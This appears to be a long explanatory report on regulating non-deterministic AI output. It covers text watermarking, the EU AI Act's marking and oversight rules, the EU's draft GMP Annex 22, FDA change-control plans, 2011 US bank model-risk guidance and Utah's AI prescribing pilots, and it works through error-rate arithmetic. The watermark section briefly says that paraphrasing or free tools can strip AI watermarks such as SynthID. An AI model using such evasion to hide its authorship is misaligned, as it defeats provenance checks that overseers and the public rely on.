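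If half the vocabulary is green for each token, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. Only about one in 75,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance. In a text of 20 tokens, the same proportion, 13 or more, would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Watermarks are therefore less reliable in short texts. Critics fear that watermarks also make writing worse, but an expert who helped draft the EU's code on marking says quality suffers only in very short texts, for which the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

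Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. Uuk reports that the mark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. It indicates that Claude was probably involved, but not which request or settings produced the text, so it can't replace a manifest.

The watermark also depends on the model having a choice of words. Android Authority gives the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example of text that leaves the model no choice. Code also leaves less room for a watermark. In a device draft, the quotations have to match the source word for word and the label is one of three, so only the reason could carry much of a watermark.

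Heavy paraphrasing can remove a watermark, though a light edit of a long document may not, according to researchers interviewed by Search Engine Journal. One of them said that free tools had defeated SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a text. A mark also doesn't prove that AI wrote the whole text, because someone who asks Claude to proofread their own writing gets a watermark in the corrections. On 20 November, Stellman wrote that most people still couldn't test for Claude's mark, because the companies tightly control the detectors and keys.

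### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that this grace period has expired and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

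The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exceptions, including source code, very short sequences of text, and outputs that pass only between machines. A narrow exemption for some business and industrial uses might cover a device draft that stays inside the manufacturer.

Organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption lets a process step replace a label. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, so a spelling check doesn't count. But the rule doesn't require anyone to measure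 how many errors the reviewer catches.

A voluntary code published in June 2026 gives providers one way to comply with the marking rules. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, signatories commit to using both signed metadata, in practice C2PA, and an invisible watermark. They may also keep a log or fingerprints of their outputs. They must offer free detection and, by 2 February 2027, give people a way to find the right detector without trying every provider's. The law requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and IPTC says that no current technique meets all four criteria. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company has signed the code.

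### A perfect record of a wrong answer

None of these rules requires a marked output to be true, and the more detailed records don't establish truth either. In five drafts, Claude Opus 5.5 gave three different labels for the same glucose meter requirement. At most one label can be right, so at least two of the drafts were wrong. All five could still have an intact hash chain, a complete manifest and proof that the claimed model wrote them.

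Records are more useful once someone suspects a mistake. OpenAI's review of past runs came too late to prevent the Medicare break-in, but it let the company warn the agency about the flaw. Records can also show how people did their work. If a reviewer approved 40 drafts in ten minutes, the approval times are good evidence that nobody read them properly.

Good records also leave far fewer outputs to recheck when someone finds a fault. Of the 337 glucose meter documents in Suzuki's experiment, 43 had pages that a model had to read from scans. If that model were found to misread decimal points, the manufacturer could use the stored prompts and hashes to find every judgment that relied on text from those 43 documents, and experts would recheck only those. Without the records, they would have to recheck all 776 judgments.

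## What do regulators accept for stochastic AI?

None of the regulators compared here accepts a technical property in place of process. The EU's draft rules for AI in medicines manufacturing require identical outputs in critical work, along with extensive process. The EU's AI Act and US bank guidance do not require identical outputs and rely on testing, oversight and change control. A pilot in Utah comes closest to replacing process, because physicians review fewer of an AI system's prescriptions as its record grows.

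### Europe's draft Annex 22

Medicines manufacturers follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. In July 2025, EU regulators published a six-page draft GMP annex on artificial intelligence. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme between medicines inspectorates. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that companies exporting to the EU must meet its GMP rules wherever they operate, so the annex also matters outside Europe.

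PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be deterministic and static, so they can't keep learning during use. The draft therefore says that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. It allows them in other work if qualified and trained people are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use.

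The draft excludes language models because their outputs can vary, but the open-weight model on Suzuki's server gave byte-identical answers as long as the hardware and settings stayed the same. A system like his would meet the draft's definition of deterministic output but still be banned as a language model. An image model that misses the same hairline crack every time would also meet the definition, and no ban would apply to it.

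### What a deterministic model still has to go through

The rest of the draft deals with such errors. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera and an image model to accept or reject vials. The model always gives the same verdict on the same picture, but the manufacturer still has a lot to do:

| Stage | What the draft requires | What could go wrong despite identical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | An expert in the process describes the intended use, including rare variations in the input | The model meets a type of vial that nobody considered |
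| Setting the standard | The expert sets acceptance criteria before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces | The model is consistently worse than the inspectors |
| Choosing test data | The data cover every relevant subgroup, in sufficient numbers and with carefully verified labels | The model always misses one kind of defect |
| Protecting test data | Developers never see the data, and the manufacturer records each use of them | The model has already learned the test pictures |
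| Examining the reasons | Reviewers check which features of the pictures led to the verdicts | The model reacts to a reflection instead of a crack |
| Running the system | Staff assess every change and monitor both performance and inputs | Somebody replaces a lamp and the pictures look different |

Meeting the requirement to test subgroups can take a lot of data. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of each of five kinds of defect, a manufacturer needs about 300 examples of each kind without a miss under the rule of three, or 1,500 in total. If one vial in 10,000 has a crack, finding 300 cracked vials in ordinary production would mean inspecting about three million.

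The model has to be at least as good as the process it replaces. If the inspectors catch 85% of cracks, a model that catches 90% can qualify. But the manufacturer first has to know the inspectors' detection rate, and Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating.

The draft then lets a tested model decide on each vial without an inspector, so a technical system can replace that process step. The manufacturer still has to keep the validation, change control and monitoring for the model.

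In one place, the draft also lets a manufacturer use technical controls, procedural controls, or both to keep test data away from developers. If the manufacturer is too small to separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only with a colleague who hasn't.

### Less testing in exchange for more review

The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. In return, the manufacturer has to write the operator's responsibility into the intended use, monitor the operator's training and performance, and keep records. It may also have to review every output, depending on the risk and how much testing it has done. Writing in Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes this as a trade and thinks the human side is harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews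 consistently.

Trading thorough testing for human review can leave more errors in the output. Suppose testing would have cut a model's error rate from 5% to 1%. If developers skip that work and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 1.5% of outputs are still wrong. If reviewers catch only 20%, as in the earlier example of subtle errors, 4% are wrong. Monitoring operators, as the draft insists, is therefore essential to this trade, and planting errors would be one way to do it.

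This option doesn't open critical work to language models. The draft's exclusion makes no exception for a model whose every output a person checks.

### From a ban to questions about guardrails

The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to a meeting summary by EMA (2026). At that February 2026 meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework, but the regulators took no position.

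By May the drafters were considering whether to stop dividing models into deterministic and probabilistic. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, said they had to decide whether to look instead at a model's impact and how manufacturers can reduce the risks. This would fit the evidence better, because a varying answer that a program can check completely may pose less risk than a consistent answer that nobody can check.

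EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session for experts followed by a closed one for the drafters. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the questions it put to the experts. Several concern guardrails, the technical controls around a model:

- How reliably can guardrails prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations?
- What human oversight is still necessary once they are in place?
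- How can they stay effective when the model changes?
- What evidence would justify relying on them?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail catches at least 95% of wrong outputs, a manufacturer needs to test it on 59 wrong outputs and have it catch them all. If 2% of the model's outputs are wrong, experts would have to grade about 2,950 outputs to find that many. Planting errors would take less work but would test only the kinds of error the experts thought of.

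EMA also asked what happens when a third party runs the guardrails. A manufacturer that uses a cloud service may be unable to see when its provider changes a filter, so it wouldn't know when to repeat the test.

Drapeau doubts that regulators would spend two days gathering evidence on a technology they did not intend to reconsider. That is plausible, although EMA also asked whether controlling generative AI could take such disproportionate effort that manufacturers should not use it for some functions. The published evidence may also lean towards industry's view. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations as leads for all six topics, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report.

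In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's article appeared.

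### Could a language model meet the other requirements?

If the final annex no longer requires determinism, language models will still have trouble with the rest of it. Drapeau identifies four controls that are hard to apply to them as written. Some of the difficulties have at least a partial remedy:

| Control in the draft | Drapeau's objection | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test data that the model has never seen | Nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data | Test on internal documents written after the model's release |
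| A record of the features behind each decision | A model's explanation of its answer is only more output | Require quotations that a reviewer can check, though they may not be what caused the answer |
| A confidence threshold below which the model returns "undecided" | A model can give a false statement a high probability | Compare repeated runs, which misses errors that every run shares |
| Control over every change | The provider can change a hosted model | Run an open-weight model and check the hashes of its files |

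His first objection, that the independence of test data can't be proved, seems too strong. The draft suggests collecting test data after training is complete, and a manufacturer that writes new investigation reports every week keeps producing documents that no earlier model can have seen. The new reports may closely resemble older published ones, so the test could still somewhat overstate the model's performance. His objection about confidence is harder to answer, because a confidence threshold lets through errors that a model repeats confidently.

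Like Köllisch, Drapeau argues that stochastic output alone isn't the obstacle, since manufacturers already validate processes whose results vary. He suggests treating a model and its reviewer as one unit, as manufacturers treat a clean room and its operators when they test sterile filling. The operators perform the whole filling procedure with a nutrient medium in place of the medicine, so that any microbes they let in will grow. The test passes only if the room is clean and the operators' technique is good.

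For AI, the manufacturer would show that a given person can produce acceptable results using a given version of a system for a given task. The test would include specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. If the person, system, version or task changed, the manufacturer would have to reassess the qualification. With 12 reviewers who each do three tasks, and four significant model updates a year, that could mean 144 reassessments a year. A stable model would therefore save a lot of work, whether or not its outputs are deterministic.

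Drapeau concludes that the final control will always be a qualified person at the point of decision. This is persuasive for accountability, since somebody has to answer for releasing a medicine. It is less persuasive for error detection, and he acknowledges that automation bias makes errors harder to catch.

### The FDA and changes agreed in advance

The FDA once described acceptable medical software in terms close to Annex 22's. A 2019 FDA discussion paper defined a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically used locked algorithms.

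That definition requires an algorithm to stay unchanged with use and to give the same result for the same input. A language model with fixed parameters and random sampling meets the first condition but can fail the second, so it isn't locked. It isn't adaptive either, because the paper's adaptive algorithms learn during use. Annex 22 is clearer because it treats "static" and "deterministic" as separate conditions.

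The 2019 paper was mainly about how to let devices change safely. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the approved plan can make those changes without a new application.

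Suppose a company sells software that detects a disease in images. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on new images and release the updated version to hospitals, as long as that version still detects at least 90% of cases in a protected test set. The company avoids a second regulatory review only because the FDA has already reviewed the test and the threshold, so much of the process still takes place, but earlier.

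For medicines, the FDA took another approach in draft guidance of January 2025, which Drapeau summarises as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. The FDA judges the risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example in the guidance, a model judges from images whether vials contain the right volume of medicine. Because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials, the decision depends less on the model.

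If the evidence for a model is too weak, the draft guidance lets the company gather more, add controls, or reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. This is more flexible than Annex 22 because it excludes no type of model at the start. It also leaves more to judgment, so two reviewers could disagree about how much extra evidence makes up for a weak model.

The FDA has been less flexible about who is responsible. Drapeau reports that an April 2026 FDA warning letter included a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI. The manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit, which would have been responsible for that review even if the output had been better.

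### What "consistently" means in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The consistency requirement applies to the level of performance, so outputs need not be identical. A system that summarises applications in different words each time could comply, but one that gave the same applicant opposite recommendations on different days would have much more trouble showing that it was accurate.

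This technical requirement comes with process requirements. Under Article 17, a provider needs a quality management system that covers design, testing, data, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Under the same article, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. In the experiments on reviewers, awareness was not enough to prevent this bias, so merely adding a warning to the manual will achieve little.

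The Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the first assessment. Article 43 doesn't waive the quality management system or human oversight, even if a provider's system is unusually accurate.

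Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to IntuitionLabs, which cites the Commission's service desk, the revised start dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

### A precedent from banking

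Banks have long relied on models that everyone expects to be wrong some of the time. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. It covered quantitative models, many of which use random simulation, and did not require identical outputs. The guidance predates today's language models, so it is a precedent for managing uncertain outputs rather than a rule written for language models.

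Its central idea was "effective challenge", a critical review of a model's assumptions and limits by informed people who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get changes made. To validate a model, the bank examined whether its design made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened.

A bank may estimate a daily loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or about two or three days in 250. If losses exceed the estimate on ten of those days, the model is probably wrong, because a correct model would have ten or more such days only about 0.03% of the time. The bank learns its actual loss every evening and doesn't need an expert to grade the model's output. A manufacturer that uses a model to judge documents rarely gets such clear feedback.

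The supervisors accepted that validation can't remove all model risk. They suggested limiting a model's use, adjusting it over time, and supplementing its results with other analysis. Banks also had to validate models they bought. If a vendor kept the details secret, the supervisors expected the bank to rely more on testing how outputs respond to different inputs and on comparing the model with others. A customer of a commercial language model can use the same methods today.

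### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments.

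The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for Nolla for 12 months, but only for the service described in the company's proposal and safety protocol. It states that relaxing the rules is not an endorsement. All other laws still apply, including those that give patients legal remedies for physical harm.

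Suppose each patient receives one prescription and the physicians find no errors. The error rate could still be higher than a clean record suggests:

| Patients without an error | What changes next | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of this record if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Physicians no longer approve in advance | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Physicians check only a weekly sample | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

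A clean record after 100 patients is weak evidence, because a system that gets one prescription in 100 wrong has more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors by then. After 500 patients without an error, a rate of one in 100 is very unlikely, but a rate of one in 1,000 is still quite compatible with the record.

These limits assume that physicians notice every error. If they notice 70% of errors, the limit after 500 patients rises to about 0.85%. The limits also apply only to the average patient. If 2% of patients take another medicine that conflicts with the treatment, the 500 would include about ten of them. Even if all ten prescriptions were correct, the error rate in that group could be as high as 26%.

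Weekly samples can reveal a persistent fault, but slowly. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a new fault makes 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. Each week's sample has an 18% chance of including a wrong prescription. On average, the physician would take between five and six weeks to find the first one, and by then about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

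That may be acceptable for mild skin treatments, in large part because the short list limits how much harm an error can do. The pilot therefore doesn't need to demonstrate an extremely low error rate. Results from the same 500 patients would be poor evidence for a system that could prescribe any drug.

In Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, an AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.24%, which is lower than Nolla's. But that is an average of only six or seven patients per drug, so it would be little evidence about most of the drugs individually. Utah Department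 of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter about the pilot from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

### The regimes compared

When these regimes let an organisation drop or reduce a step, they generally require test results, added controls or a record of performance, and they never accept identical output alone.

| Regime | Technical property required | Process required | Can one replace the other? |
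|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22, critical use | A static model with identical outputs for identical inputs; no language models | Defined use, independent testing, change control and monitoring | Partly. A tested model can replace a person's decision on each item, and human review can make up for less testing. Neither admits a language model |
| Draft Annex 22, other uses of language models | None specified | Qualified people take responsibility for whether outputs are suitable | No. Technical controls don't remove that responsibility |
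| FDA, medical devices | No general rule of identical outputs, though early AI devices were typically locked | Regulatory review, a quality system and control of changes | Partly. Tests agreed in advance can replace a new application for planned changes |
| FDA, draft guidance for medicines | Enough evidence that the model is credible for its use | A seven-step assessment in proportion to the risk | Partly. Added controls or other evidence can make up for a weaker model |
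| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, kept up consistently | Quality management, human oversight and monitoring | Mostly no. Changes assessed in advance can avoid a new assessment |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | None on identical outputs; performance suited to the model's use | Independent challenge, validation, monitoring and governance | Partly. Limits on use and other analysis can make up for a model's weaknesses, but validation remains |
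| Utah acne pilot | A choice limited to a short list of skin treatments | Physician review in three stages, under a 12-month agreement | Partly. Review shrinks as the number of patients grows, but sampling continues |
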